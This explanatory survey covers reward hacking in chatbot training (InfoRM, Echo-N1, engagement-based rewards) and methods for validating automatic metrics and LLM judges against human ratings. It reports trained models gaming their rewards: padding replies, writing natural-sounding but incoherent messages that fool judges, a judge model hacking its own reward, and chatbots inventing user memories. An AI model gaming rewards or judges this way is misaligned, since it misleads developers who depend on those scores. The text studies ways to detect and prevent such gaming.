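Miao and colleagues tried to make a single reward model less sensitive to irrelevant details. Their model, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which limits how much information about a reply can reach the part of the model that calculates the score. InfoRM first converts the reply into a list of numbers, *s*, with random noise added. A small network *g* then calculates the reward from *s*. For a preferred reply *y*⁺ and a rejected reply *y*⁻, training minimises

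$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(g(s^+)-g(s^-)\big)+\eta\sum_{y\in\{y^+,\,y^-\}}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s\mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)$$

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second penalises the information in *s*, with η setting the weight of the penalty. A number in *s* that has mean 0 and variance 1 for every reply carries no information and adds no penalty. If a reply gives it a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1, the penalty before weighting is ½(2² + 0.1 − 1 − ln 0.1), or 2.7 nats. Training therefore tends to keep a detail only if it helps enough to predict people's choices. This does not remove every bias, because length predicts people's choices when they mostly chose longer replies.

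InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model on preference pairs like those in its training data. On RewardBench, a collection of pairs from other sources, it was 1.2 to 3.8 percentage points more accurate for all four language models.

### Detecting hacked replies as outliers

InfoRM also provides a way to detect hacking. Miao and colleagues found that hacked replies had values of *s* far from those of the original model's replies, whereas normal replies from the tuned model stayed close. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance *D*, which takes into account how much each number usually varies:

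$$D^2=(s-\bar s)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\bar s)$$

Here *s̄* is the average of *s* over the original model's replies, and Σ describes how the values in *s* vary together across those replies. Suppose *s* has just two unrelated numbers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A reply that differs from the average by 2 on the first and 0.1 on the second has *D*² = 4 + 1 = 5. A reply that differs by 0.5 on both has *D*² = 0.25 + 25 = 25.25, because 0.5 is five standard deviations for the second number.

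If the original model's values follow a normal distribution, *D*² follows a chi-squared distribution. With two numbers, only 1% of the original replies would have a *D*² above 9.2, so the test would flag only the second reply. The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of the tuned model's replies that the test flags. In the experiments with a standard reward model, the MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply. Developers can use such a rise as a signal to stop training.

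The evidence that outliers are hacked replies comes from GPT-4, which Miao and colleagues prompted to look for excessive caution, answers that missed the point, and padded or repetitive text. In a standard reward model's internal values, outliers did not reliably match GPT-4's labels, so the method depends on InfoRM. A flagged reply may also be a real improvement that differs from anything the original model wrote, while dull agreement of the kind Yoshida and colleagues noticed may be too ordinary for the test to flag.

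The same distance can serve as a penalty, which Miao and colleagues call IBL. They subtract γ*D* from each reply's reward, where γ sets the penalty's strength. Unlike a KL penalty, IBL lets the model use new wording freely as long as *s* stays in its usual range. A low MOP after training with IBL is weak evidence of success, since the penalty directly reduces the distance that MOP measures.

GPT-4 compared replies from models tuned with InfoRM and IBL with replies from models tuned using other methods. Half the training prompts focused on helpfulness and half on avoiding harmful answers. For each kind of test prompt, the table shows the percentage of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the four language models. Lower values indicate stronger competing methods.

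| Opponent | Lead on helpfulness | Lead on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 52 | 68 |
| Standard reward model with KL penalty | 60 | 20 |
| Ensemble, average score | 26 | 41 |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 32 | 43 |
| Ensemble, score reduced for disagreement | 32 | 46 |
| WARM | 46 | 51 |
| InfoRM alone | 6 | 21 |
| InfoRM with KL penalty | 40 | 6 |

The KL penalty made the standard model a much stronger opponent on harmlessness but a slightly weaker one on helpfulness, and it had a similar effect on InfoRM. Ensembles did better than the standard model on both kinds of prompt, and the plain average did at least as well as the more cautious rules. These comparisons are indirect, because they rank the opponents by how well they did against the same rival.

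InfoRM alone did not always beat the KL penalty, which takes less computation. On harmlessness prompts with the language model Qwen2.5, InfoRM won 29.7% of comparisons against the standard reward model with a KL penalty and lost 37.8%. GPT-4 judged all these comparisons, so a team whose users want empathy or enjoyable conversation would still need people to judge the responses.

### Beating a reference reply in Echo-N1

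Echo-N1 is a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot from NatureSelect, aimed at Chinese users. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) describe in *Echo-N1* how the company trained it with one reward for empathy and another for sounding human. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write replies of varying quality for the empathy training pairs, and annotators checked the results.

The researchers trained two kinds of empathy reward model on these pairs. WorldPM, a scalar model with 72 billion parameters, outputs only a score. The other, a generative model with 32 billion parameters, infers what the user needs, explains its reasoning and then chooses between two replies.

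| Reward model | Accuracy, similar pairs | Accuracy, pairs from another source | Result during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar (WorldPM) | 98.0% | 78.3% | Replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps |
| Generative | 93.3% | 69.0% | Reward rose steadily without a sudden jump |

The scalar model was more accurate on both tests but much easier to exploit. The accuracy gap is partly due to the scoring, which counted the generative model as correct only if it chose the better reply in both orders. Zhang and colleagues trace the hacking to their training pairs, in which preferred replies tended to be longer. Both models learned from these pairs, so the generative model may have been harder to exploit because it relied less on length. However, its judgements were also converted into rewards differently, which could explain the difference.

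The chatbot received a reward of 1 if its reply beat a fixed reference reply and 0 otherwise. The reference was a reply by Gemini rated 3 out of 5. To test this design, Zhang and colleagues tried different forms of reward with the scalar model. Hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was the model's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was the probability of beating a reference. Using a binary reward instead of a probability also delayed hacking, but neither change made the scalar model safe to optimise against.

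A small example shows why these changes help. Suppose the reference scores 1, and padding raises a reply's score from 3 to 6:

| Form of reward | Before padding | After padding | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Probability of beating the reference | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Binary | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Once a reply clearly beats the reference, further padding adds little or nothing to the reward. But if padding raises a reply's score from 0 to 3, the binary reward still rises from 0 to 1. The design limits how much the chatbot can gain from a flaw in the reward model, but it does not correct the flaw.

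A binary reward also discards information. If every sampled reply beats the reference, or none does, they all get the same reward, so the chatbot learns nothing from comparing them. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed prompts on which the chatbot already consistently beat the reference. Developers also have to prepare a reference for every prompt, and a generative judge must generate reasoning for every reply.

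The generative judge could also hack its own reward during training. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded it only for choosing the right reply, its reward soon levelled off and its results on held-out pairs got worse. They avoided this by multiplying the reward for a correct choice by a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of its reasoning.

### Natural sentences that do not make sense

Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem with the human-likeness reward. To compute it, they first prompted commercial language models to decide whether a person or a machine had written a message. The chatbot's reward kept rising while its messages became stranger. One rambling message about secular morality ended by repeating "you", and Gemini judged it human with 95% confidence, treating the repetition as a sign of strong emotion.

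The researchers then trained two judge models of their own. One took only the message as input, and the other also took the conversation. To train the second to check whether a reply made sense, they replaced the last reply in human conversations with a generated one, and swapped users' final messages between conversations.

| Judge | Accuracy, ordinary test | Accuracy, earlier hacked messages |
|---|---|---|
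| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 42.1% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 43.7% | 28.1% |
| Trained without context | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| Trained with context | 89.5% | 31.3% |

The judge without context did better on both tests, but training against it caused severe hacking, with the chatbot writing natural-sounding messages that did not fit the conversation. Zhang and colleagues found only the judge with context usable for reinforcement learning, even though it missed most of the earlier hacked messages. A judge's ability to detect earlier hacks was therefore a poor predictor of whether it would resist new ones.

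### How good the finished Echo-N1 is

The evidence that the finished chatbot performs well is less convincing than the evidence about reward hacking. On the company's own empathy test, a model judge preferred Echo-N1's reply to that of its base model, Qwen3-32B, in 79.9% of comparisons. It preferred Echo-N1's reply to that of Kimi-K2, a leading general-purpose model, in only 38.0%.

Echo-N1 met the company's success criteria in 14 of 30 conversations with simulated users, according to the paper's text, although the case-by-case results list 17 successes. Its base model never succeeded. The final score, which combined several measures from these conversations, was 73.5 for Echo-N1, 29.7 for the base model and 90.8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

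Training also lowered the model's score on the company's test of basic conversational skills, such as remembering earlier messages and keeping a consistent identity. The score fell from 45.5 for the base model to 29.1 after fine-tuning on example conversations, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 34.6.

The company evaluated its own product with these tests, which it also designed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the main judge and had also written the reference replies used in training, so the tests may favour replies in its style. Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of the trained chatbot, although their conclusion lists human evaluation as part of their test suite.

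### Rewarding a user's wish to stay

All these rewards score a single reply. A reward can also depend on whether the user wants to continue, but Pang and colleagues' experiment showed that selecting replies simply to get an answer can make a chatbot more provocative. *Dialogue Model Optimization via Agent Game and Adaptive Tree-based GRPO* (Peng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a simulated user's predicted wish to leave. The reward should then fall when the user is losing interest, even if they are still answering.

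Their simulator learned from conversations between players and characters in an online game. Before each message, it marks whether the user continues or leaves. If *P* is the probability it gives to leaving after the chatbot's reply, the immediate reward is

$$r=1-\min(2\alpha P,\,1)$$

The factor α starts at 1 and rises to 1.2 over 100 training steps, so the simulated user becomes harder to please. With *P* = 0.2, the reward falls from 0.6 to 0.52.

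Like CollabLLM, Peng and colleagues also simulate several continuations of each reply. They give 30% of the weight to the immediate reward and 70% to the average reward at the end of those continuations. For example, a joke that earns 0.86 immediately scores 0.26 overall if every continuation ends with the user leaving, for a reward of 0. A question that earns 0.78 immediately and an average of 0.80 at the end of its continuations scores 0.79. To save computation, the method simulates up to five exchanges ahead at the start of a conversation and fewer as the conversation goes on.

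Peng and colleagues tested the method with simulated users, with GPT-5 as a judge and with people. Five experts, who did not know which model they were using, held 20 conversations with each model and rated it from 1 to 4 on several qualities. The table compares the 14-billion-parameter chatbot before and after reinforcement learning:

| Measure | Source | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges per conversation | Simulated users | 3.91 | 5.23 |
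| Exchanges per conversation | People | 4.53 | 4.95 |
| Engagingness | GPT-5 | 3.70 | 3.82 |
| Engagingness | People | 2.79 | 2.77 |
| Consistency | People | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Diversity | People | 2.92 | 3.01 |

People talked to the tuned chatbot for longer but did not find it more engaging. Their conversations lengthened by about a third as much as those with simulated users. Peng and colleagues report that the average human evaluation score rose from 3.24 to 3.36, but that average includes the number of exchanges. Without the number of exchanges, the average rose only from 2.92 to 2.97, a small difference for so few conversations.

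The experiment does not show that the reward alone prevents stalling, because the chatbot's prompt, which was the same for every model Peng and colleagues compared, already prohibited meaningless phrases intended to keep the user talking. The reward also penalises every wish to leave, although a user may leave because the chatbot has solved their problem. Developers could ask a sample of real users why they left, and remove the penalty for endings like those that satisfied users describe.

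## Choosing automatic metrics and checking them against people

Developers may compare dozens of versions of a dialogue model between rounds of human evaluation, so they rely on automatic metrics. Some metrics compare a reply with one that a person wrote. Others estimate the reply's quality from the conversation alone, measure how predictable it is, or use a language model's rating. Each kind misses different faults, and developers can trust a metric only after comparing its scores with people's on conversations like their own system's.

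### Overlap with a human-written reply

Reference-based metrics measure how similar a reply is to a reference, usually what a person said at the same point in a recorded conversation. The best known is BLEU, which comes from machine translation. It counts how many of the reply's n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) also occur in the reference. If *p*ₙ is the share that match, the score is

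$$\text{BLEU-}N=b\,\exp\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p_n\Big)$$

The factor *b* lowers the score if the reply is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. BLEU-2 uses single words and two-word sequences, while BLEU-4 uses sequences of up to four words.

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give an example short enough to score by hand. A restaurant customer asks for the check, and the system answers, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." Their scores treat punctuation marks as words and split "i'll" in two, so the reply has 12 tokens and 11 pairs. The table compares it with the recorded reply and with another reply that a crowd worker wrote:

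| Reference | Matching tokens | Matching pairs | BLEU-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ok, how was everything?" | 1 of 12 | 0 of 11 | 0.03 |
| "i'll be right back with it." | 7 of 12 | 2 of 11 | 0.33 |

The second score is the square root of 7/12 × 2/11. The only match with the recorded reply is the comma. With no matching pairs, BLEU-2 would be zero, but software often substitutes a small number for a missing match. Using 0.1 here reproduces the published 0.03. People rated the system's reply 5 out of 5 on average.

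METEOR also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, and ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in both replies in the same order. Embedding-based metrics go further and compare meanings. A word embedding is a vector, calculated so that words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. The simplest of these metrics averages the vectors in each reply and takes the cosine of the angle between the two averages, *u* and *v*:

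$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Averaging can hide an important difference. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone writes that they have never felt sadder, and the proposed reply expresses happiness for them. People gave this reply a low score, but the embedding metrics gave it a high one, possibly because the vector for "happy" is close to the vector for "welcome", which occurs in the reference reply.

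Reference-based metrics should work better when there are few acceptable answers, but even then they can disagree with each other. In *ES-MemEval*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions about a user's earlier emotional-support conversations. When they gave GPT-4o the four most relevant past sessions instead of as much of the history as would fit, its word-overlap score fell from 26.6 to 23.9. BERTScore, which uses embeddings that depend on the surrounding sentence, stayed at 54.2, and the score from an LLM judge rose from 1.25 to 1.33 out of 2.

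The disagreement comes mainly from questions that the model should have declined to answer. On these, the word-overlap score fell from 66.7 to 12.7, while the judge's score fell only from 1.67 to 1.30. A correct refusal scores low on word overlap if its wording differs from the reference, which may explain part of the gap.

### Metrics that need no reference

A conversation can continue well in many ways, so researchers developed metrics that do not need a reference reply. USR uses a regression to combine three scores from the language model RoBERTa into an overall score. One estimates how natural the wording is, and the other two estimate how well the reply fits the conversation and the facts it should draw on.

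FED estimates how a user might react. It calculates how likely a chat model is to continue the conversation with certain positive and negative remarks, and subtracts the likelihood of the negative remarks from that of the positive ones. The follow-up reward of Zhang, Chong and colleagues applies the same idea to training.

Yoshida and colleagues used perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, as a rough check of how fluent a system's replies were. A low value is weak evidence of quality because dull replies are predictable in almost any conversation. Developers can also use the system's own model to calculate the perplexity of real people's replies, which measures how well the system predicts human conversation. This is impossible for a chatbot that only selects from stored replies.

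An LLM judge reads the conversation and a description of the quality being assessed, then gives a score or chooses between replies. Developers can assess a new quality by changing the prompt, and the judge can work with or without a reference answer. For example, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers against a reference from 0 to 2, and rate whole conversations from 1 to 5 without one.

### Early comparisons with human ratings

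By 2016, many researchers were using BLEU to evaluate chatbots, although few had checked whether it matched human judgement in conversation. Liu and colleagues asked 25 volunteers to rate replies to 20 Twitter conversations and 20 conversations from a technical forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five replies: one picked at random, three that computer models had chosen or written, and one by a person.

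Three years later, Gupta and colleagues tested whether more references would help. Crowd workers wrote four extra replies at each of 6,740 points in a collection of everyday conversations called DailyDialog. The researchers compared each system reply with all five references and kept the highest score. The table gives Spearman correlations with human ratings of single replies in both studies:

| Metric | Twitter, one reference | Ubuntu, one reference | DailyDialog, one reference | DailyDialog, five references |
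|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Average embedding | 0.23 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations was statistically significant. The human ratings were consistent enough that a better metric could have correlated with them, since the average ratings from two halves of the volunteers had a correlation of about 0.95. BLEU's result on Twitter also depended partly on punctuation and common words such as "the". When Liu and colleagues removed these, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20.

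The metrics could still separate systems clearly. On the Ubuntu data, average embedding similarity was 0.58 for one neural model and 0.13 for another, each with a margin of error of 0.003. With margins this small, the difference would probably recur in another sample from the same source, but it does not show that people would prefer the first model.

Extra references improved the correlation with human ratings for every metric that Gupta and colleagues tested, but no correlation exceeded 0.30. Most of the improvement came from the first three to five references, and it levelled off at about eight. The extra references also corrected the ranking of human-written replies. With one reference, their average BLEU-2 score was lower than that of three of the four systems, but with several it was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for the best system.

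Variety was also hard to measure. A popular metric is the share of word pairs in a system's output that are distinct. It had a correlation of −0.13 with people's ratings of the variety among several replies to the same message. A metric of how well the replies covered the different references reached 0.21, partly because strange but irrelevant text did not raise its score.

In 2022, Ji and colleagues compared automatic metrics with their human ratings of ten chatbots. Across the chatbots' average scores, the Pearson correlation with the human ratings was −0.88 for BLEU-4, −0.80 for ROUGE-L and −0.32 for METEOR. A developer who picked the chatbot with the highest BLEU-4 score would probably have picked one that people disliked. This may be because the best-rated chatbots selected specific replies written by people, while the worst-rated ones generated common phrases that overlap with many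 reference replies.

The reference-free metrics did better, but unevenly. FED's overall correlation was 0.59 with the smaller of two chat models and 0.53 with the larger. It was good at identifying chatbots that repeated themselves (0.84), but its scores had almost no relationship with how interesting people found a chatbot (0.03). USR's overall correlation was −0.23, although its component for fit with the facts correlated at 0.75 with staying on topic. With only ten chatbots, the 95% interval around FED's 0.59 runs from about −0.06 to 0.89, so even this result could be due to chance. The interval for BLEU-4, −0.97 to −0.57, excludes zero.

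*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) summarises the conclusions of a 2021 workshop. Reference-free metrics improved on word overlap but agreed only moderately with people, and this agreement varied between datasets and was often lower in long conversations. In a competition with nine teams, combining several metrics helped, but performance fell on data that the teams had not used for development. The report recommends using automatic metrics to supplement human evaluation.

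### How well LLM judges agree with people now

LLM judges have since become common, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare them with people. In *Dialogue-SWEBench*, King and Flanigan (2026) tested programming assistants that have to find out what a simulated user wants before fixing the code. They combined four language models with three assistant designs to make twelve systems, and collected human ratings of 30 conversations per system. The LLM judge rated naturalness and coherence from 1 to 3.

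*MultiTalk* (2026) evaluates speech models that take the part of a named person in a recorded meeting. The recordings last 33 minutes on average. Two LLM judges rated the models' contributions on qualities such as relevance, keeping track of speakers and handling disagreement. To check the judges, the researchers collected human ratings of 20 samples from each of five models.

The table also includes Gandhi and colleagues' study of imitating human replies and Dou and colleagues' comparison of tutoring assistants. Like alpha, kappa (κ) is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement.

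| Study | What the judge assessed | Judge | Sample | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and Flanigan | Whether a message asks for information | GPT-5-mini | Single messages | κ = 0.87 |
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness | Gemma 4 31B | 360 conversations | κ = 0.70 |
| King and Flanigan | Naturalness | Gemma 4 31B | 42 pairs of systems | 100% in the right order |
| King and Flanigan | Coherence | Gemma 4 31B | 360 conversations | κ = 0.51 |
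| King and Flanigan | Coherence | Gemma 4 31B | 51 pairs of systems | 84.3% in the right order |
| *MultiTalk* | Contributions to a meeting, final score | Gemma 4 31B | 100 samples | Spearman 0.90 |
| *MultiTalk* | Contributions to a meeting, final score | Qwen3.5-27B | 100 samples | Spearman 0.85 |
| Gandhi and colleagues | Meaning and completeness | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 replies | Correlation above 0.5 |
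| Gandhi and colleagues | Intention and style | Claude Opus 4.5 | 50 replies | Correlation 0.34 to 0.35 |
| Dou and colleagues | Tutoring of simulated students | GPT-4o | 27 group averages | Spearman 0.77 |

Most of these figures are far above the early correlations for BLEU, but they cannot be used to rank the judges, because they come from different conversations and use different measures (kappa, correlation and the share of systems placed in the right order). A current judge may do better, since the judges tested were either small models or older ones, and newer models are better than those older ones.

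### Single replies and whole systems

Item-level agreement is agreement on single replies or conversations, and system-level agreement is agreement on systems' average scores. The two can differ widely. In King and Flanigan's results for coherence, the judge's scores agreed only moderately with people's on individual conversations but put 43 of 51 pairs of systems in the right order.

Averaging explains much of the difference. Suppose that a share *B* of the variance in scores comes from differences between systems, and that this share is the same for people and the judge. If the judge's correlation with people is *r*_S for the systems' true averages and *r*_W for conversations within a system, the correlation over all the conversations together is

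$$r=B\,r_S+(1-B)\,r_W$$

Take a judge with *r*_S = 0.95 and *r*_W = 0.3. If the systems are similar and *B* is 0.1, the correlation for single conversations is only 0.37. Averaging 100 conversations per system reduces the variation within systems to a hundredth, and the correlation between the averages is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.95+0.9\times0.3/100}{0.1+0.9/100}\approx0.90$$

If the systems differed enough for *B* to be 0.6, the correlation for single conversations would rise to 0.69 without any change in the judge's ability to distinguish two conversations with the same system. The five speech models in *MultiTalk* differed widely. On the Chinese meetings, two scored below 0.4 out of 100 and two scored about 16. Any competent judge could recognise such failures, so part of the correlation of 0.90 probably comes from easy cases.

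Developers should choose an agreement statistic that fits how the metric will be used. A training reward has to distinguish between replies to the same message, so item-level agreement matters most, ideally measured within a single system. A metric for comparing finished systems mainly needs to get their average scores right.

System-level figures also need careful interpretation. King and Flanigan counted only pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so this excluded 24 pairs for naturalness and 15 for coherence, probably the hardest to order. Averaging also does not remove a judge's bias towards a particular system, because the bias shifts the scores of all that system's conversations in the same direction.

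### The quality and the rubric

Agreement tends to be higher when the question is specific. In King and Flanigan's study, kappa was 0.87 for whether a message asks for information, 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. The model that classified messages was different from the one that rated naturalness and coherence, so specificity may not explain the whole difference. Finch and colleagues also found that human annotators agreed more on most specific behaviours than on general ratings.

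Gandhi and colleagues' results also suggest that style and intention are harder to judge than meaning, but their sample was small. With 50 replies, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.08 to 0.57 for a correlation of 0.35, and 0.26 to 0.68 for a correlation of 0.5. A developer would need a few hundred rated replies to be confident of a difference that size.

A rubric defines what each score means. Under King and Flanigan's rubric for coherence, the judge checks whether each message follows logically from the conversation and whether the messages together lead towards a solution. A system scores 3 if it meets both criteria, 2 if it meets one and 1 if it meets neither. The rubric is easier to apply than a general request to rate coherence, but a 2 does not show which criterion the system failed. Storing the result for each criterion separately would keep that information and let developers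 measure agreement on each criterion.

Some conversations also require a judge to weigh one quality against another. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges, with a small human check, to evaluate chatbots talking to simulated users who grew steadily more hostile and tried to justify bad behaviour. The chatbots usually remained safe and polite but struggled to show empathy without weakening their ethical guidance, and these failures became more likely as emotions escalated. A judge that agrees with people about politeness may therefore still miss the main problem. A human check should cover both empathy and ethical guidance, and include later turns, where the two are most likely to conflict.

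### When 87% agreement gives a low kappa

A judge can give the same score as people almost every time and still be poor at finding bad conversations. In *ES-MemEval*, exact agreement was 86.7%, but kappa was only 0.19. The ordinary, unweighted kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ that would occur by chance if each rater kept using the scores equally often:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

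With this formula, the two figures imply that chance agreement was already about 84%. This can easily happen when nearly every conversation gets the same score. Here are 100 invented conversations, all rated 4 or 5:

| | Judge gives 4 | Judge gives 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Person gives 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Person gives 5 | 1 | 85 |

The judge and the person agree on 87 of the 100 conversations. But the person gives a 5 in 86% of cases and the judge in 97%, so they would agree 84% of the time by chance (0.86 × 0.97 + 0.14 × 0.03), and kappa is 0.20. The judge marked down only 2 of the 14 conversations that the person marked down. A judge that gave every conversation a 5 would have 86% agreement and a kappa of zero.

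*ES-MemEval*'s conversation ratings were similarly bunched. When the models had access to the user's history, most averages from the GPT-4o judge were between 4.3 and 5.0 out of 5. The averages are consistent with 19 rated conversations per model, in which case the gap between Mistral-24B's 4.9 and GPT-4o's 5.0 would come from only two rating points in total. The order of the two models is meaningful only if people agree with the judge on those points.

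A low kappa in such a sample doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is bad in general. If people gave half the conversations a 4 and the judge did too, 87% agreement would produce a kappa of 0.74. Developers can learn more by deliberately including poor conversations in the human check and publishing the full table of scores. Quadratic weighting, which King and Flanigan used, counts a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement. This suits ordered scales, but the result still depends on how spread out the ratings are.

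### Length, position and model family

LLM judges are commonly suspected of favouring long replies, but this preference is not inevitable. Gandhi and colleagues' judge gave rising scores to padded, reassuring replies that never won a comparison with a real one. However, King and Flanigan's judge rated conversations with GPT-5 as less natural and coherent than those with GPT-5-mini, although GPT-5's were longer, averaging 12 to 17 turns against 2 to 8. GPT-5 often asked unnecessary questions and sometimes repeated parts of its hidden instructions. The naturalness rubric included clear and concise communication, which may have helped the judge to penalise this.

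Judges that compare two replies can also favour one because of its position. The generative judge for the Echo-N1 chatbot was right in both orders for 93.3% of pairs similar to its training data and 69.0% of pairs from another source, so the order changed its verdict in at most 6.7% of the first group and 31.0% of the second. Running every comparison in both orders takes twice as many judgements, but it gives each reply the same advantage from position and shows how often the verdict changes.

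A judge may also be biased towards replies from its own model or related ones. In *ES-MemEval*, GPT-4o judged conversations in which it had also simulated the user, and some of the chatbots it rated were versions of GPT-4o. It gave GPT-4o a perfect 5.00 for memory, personalisation and emotional support when the chatbot had access to the user's history. But when the chatbots had no history, it rated GPT-4o below the smaller Phi-3-Medium on all three. Neither result shows whether the judge was biased, because the perfect scores might have been deserved and the lower ones might still have been too high.

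Only human ratings of the same conversations can separate bias from quality. Let *m* be the judge's average score and *h* the human average. A simple estimate of own-family bias is

$$(m_{\text{own}}-h_{\text{own}})-(m_{\text{other}}-h_{\text{other}})$$

Suppose the judge gives its own family 4.6 and people give it 4.1, while other systems get 4.2 from the judge and 4.0 from people. The judge scores all the systems higher than people do, but it favours its own family by an extra 0.3 points. Using a judge from a family that has no system in the comparison avoids this problem. In *MultiTalk*, none of the five speech models was related to Gemma, whereas one was related to Qwen3.5-27B, and Gemma's scores matched people's more closely on every group of qualities. Gemma may also have been the better judge for other reasons.

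### Agreement after optimisation

A correlation or kappa measures agreement on the sampled replies, but optimisation changes which replies are common. Suppose a judge agrees with people on about 90% of ordinary replies but only 10% of replies that use a particular trick. If 2% of the original model's replies use the trick, overall agreement is 88%. If tuning against the judge raises that share to 60%, the same judge's agreement with people falls to 42%.

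Some ways to trick a judge are visible in ordinary results. In *ES-MemEval*, GPT-3.5 scored 2.95 out of 5 for long-term memory without access to the earlier conversations, while GPT-4o scored only 1.84. Chen and colleagues attribute such high scores to chatbots inventing plausible experiences for the user. A dialogue model trained to raise this judge's scores could learn to invent memories, which would be especially harmful in emotional support.

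Simple formulas have loopholes too. *MultiTalk* scores participation by comparing the time between a model's first and last contributions to a meeting with the same span for the person it replaced. If that person spoke throughout, a model could get nearly full marks by speaking once at the start and once at the end. The speech model PersonaPlex scored 97.9 out of 100 for participation, although its final score for content was the lowest of the five, at 2.5. The participation score is useful for spotting a model that stays silent, but it would make a poor reward.

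Metrics trained on human ratings can also be fooled. Gupta and colleagues mention ADEM, an early example, which other researchers fooled with replies designed for the purpose. A metric that has never been used as a training target may seem reliable because nobody has yet looked for its weaknesses.

As a safeguard, developers can keep a metric from a different family than the training metric out of both training and model selection. If the score used for training rises while the held-out score stays flat or falls, people should read the replies before anyone relies on either score.

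## Deciding from automatic and human results whether a system has improved

After tuning a dialogue model, developers usually have reward model scores, results from other automatic metrics and a limited number of human judgements. These measures often disagree, and developers who choose between them after seeing the results can pick the one that supports the conclusion they prefer. They should therefore decide which measure will determine whether the system has improved before collecting any results.

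### Choosing the measures in advance

The automatic measures should include a held-out metric. For example, if the reward model was trained on empathy ratings, developers could use an LLM judge from another model family to compare how empathetic the replies are, and could also track reply length. If only the reward model's score has risen, developers should find out why before they pay for a large human evaluation.

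The main question for the human raters must also stay fixed. People may find the tuned system more empathetic and still prefer talking to the original. Developers who ask about both and report the more favourable answer have two chances to claim success. With twelve questions, if the two systems were equally good and the answers to different questions were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Naming one question as the main result avoids this problem.

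In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend writing an analysis plan before collecting human judgements. The plan can name the main question, the statistical test, the treatment of ties and the criteria for excluding raters. It should also fix the number of comparisons, because a team that tests for significance after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result will find a difference between two equal systems about 14% of the time instead of 5%. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for documenting human evaluations, has entries for the number and type of evaluators and for the calculation behind the sample size.

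### How many comparisons to collect

Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. In an example from Card and colleagues, 65% of people prefer dialogue system B to system A. A study would find a significant difference more than 80% of the time with 100 people, but only about 30% of the time with 25.

The smaller study would also exaggerate any difference it found, because a result is significant only if at least 18 of the 25 people (72%) prefer B.

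For pairwise choices without ties, the number of independent comparisons needed for 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

where *p* is the tuned system's true win rate. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
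| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 195 |
| 65% | about 85 |

With 100 comparisons, a team can reliably detect an improvement only if the new system's true win rate is about 64% or more. Halving the lead over 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices for generated text, the median human evaluation covers 100 texts. If a system wins 52 of 100 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 42% to 62%, so the result does not show that the two systems are equal.

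Testing several questions requires more comparisons. A team that tests twelve questions separately can divide the 5% significance threshold by twelve to limit false positives. Detecting a 55% win rate on any one question then takes about 1,370 comparisons.

### Ties and repeated raters

Ties change the calculation. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that the tuned system wins and *l* the share it loses. A good approximation is

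$$n\approx\frac{7.85\,(w+l)}{(w-l)^2}$$

If the tuned system wins 40% of comparisons, loses 30% and ties 30%, it leads by ten percentage points, and the team needs about 550 comparisons to detect this lead. Without ties, the same lead would be 55% against 45% and would take about 785 comparisons to detect. Ties make a given lead easier to detect because they add no random variation in favour of either system.

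Suppose 30% of comparisons are ties and the tuned system wins 55% of the rest. Its lead is then only seven percentage points, and the team needs about 1,100 comparisons. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately lets readers see whether this is the case.

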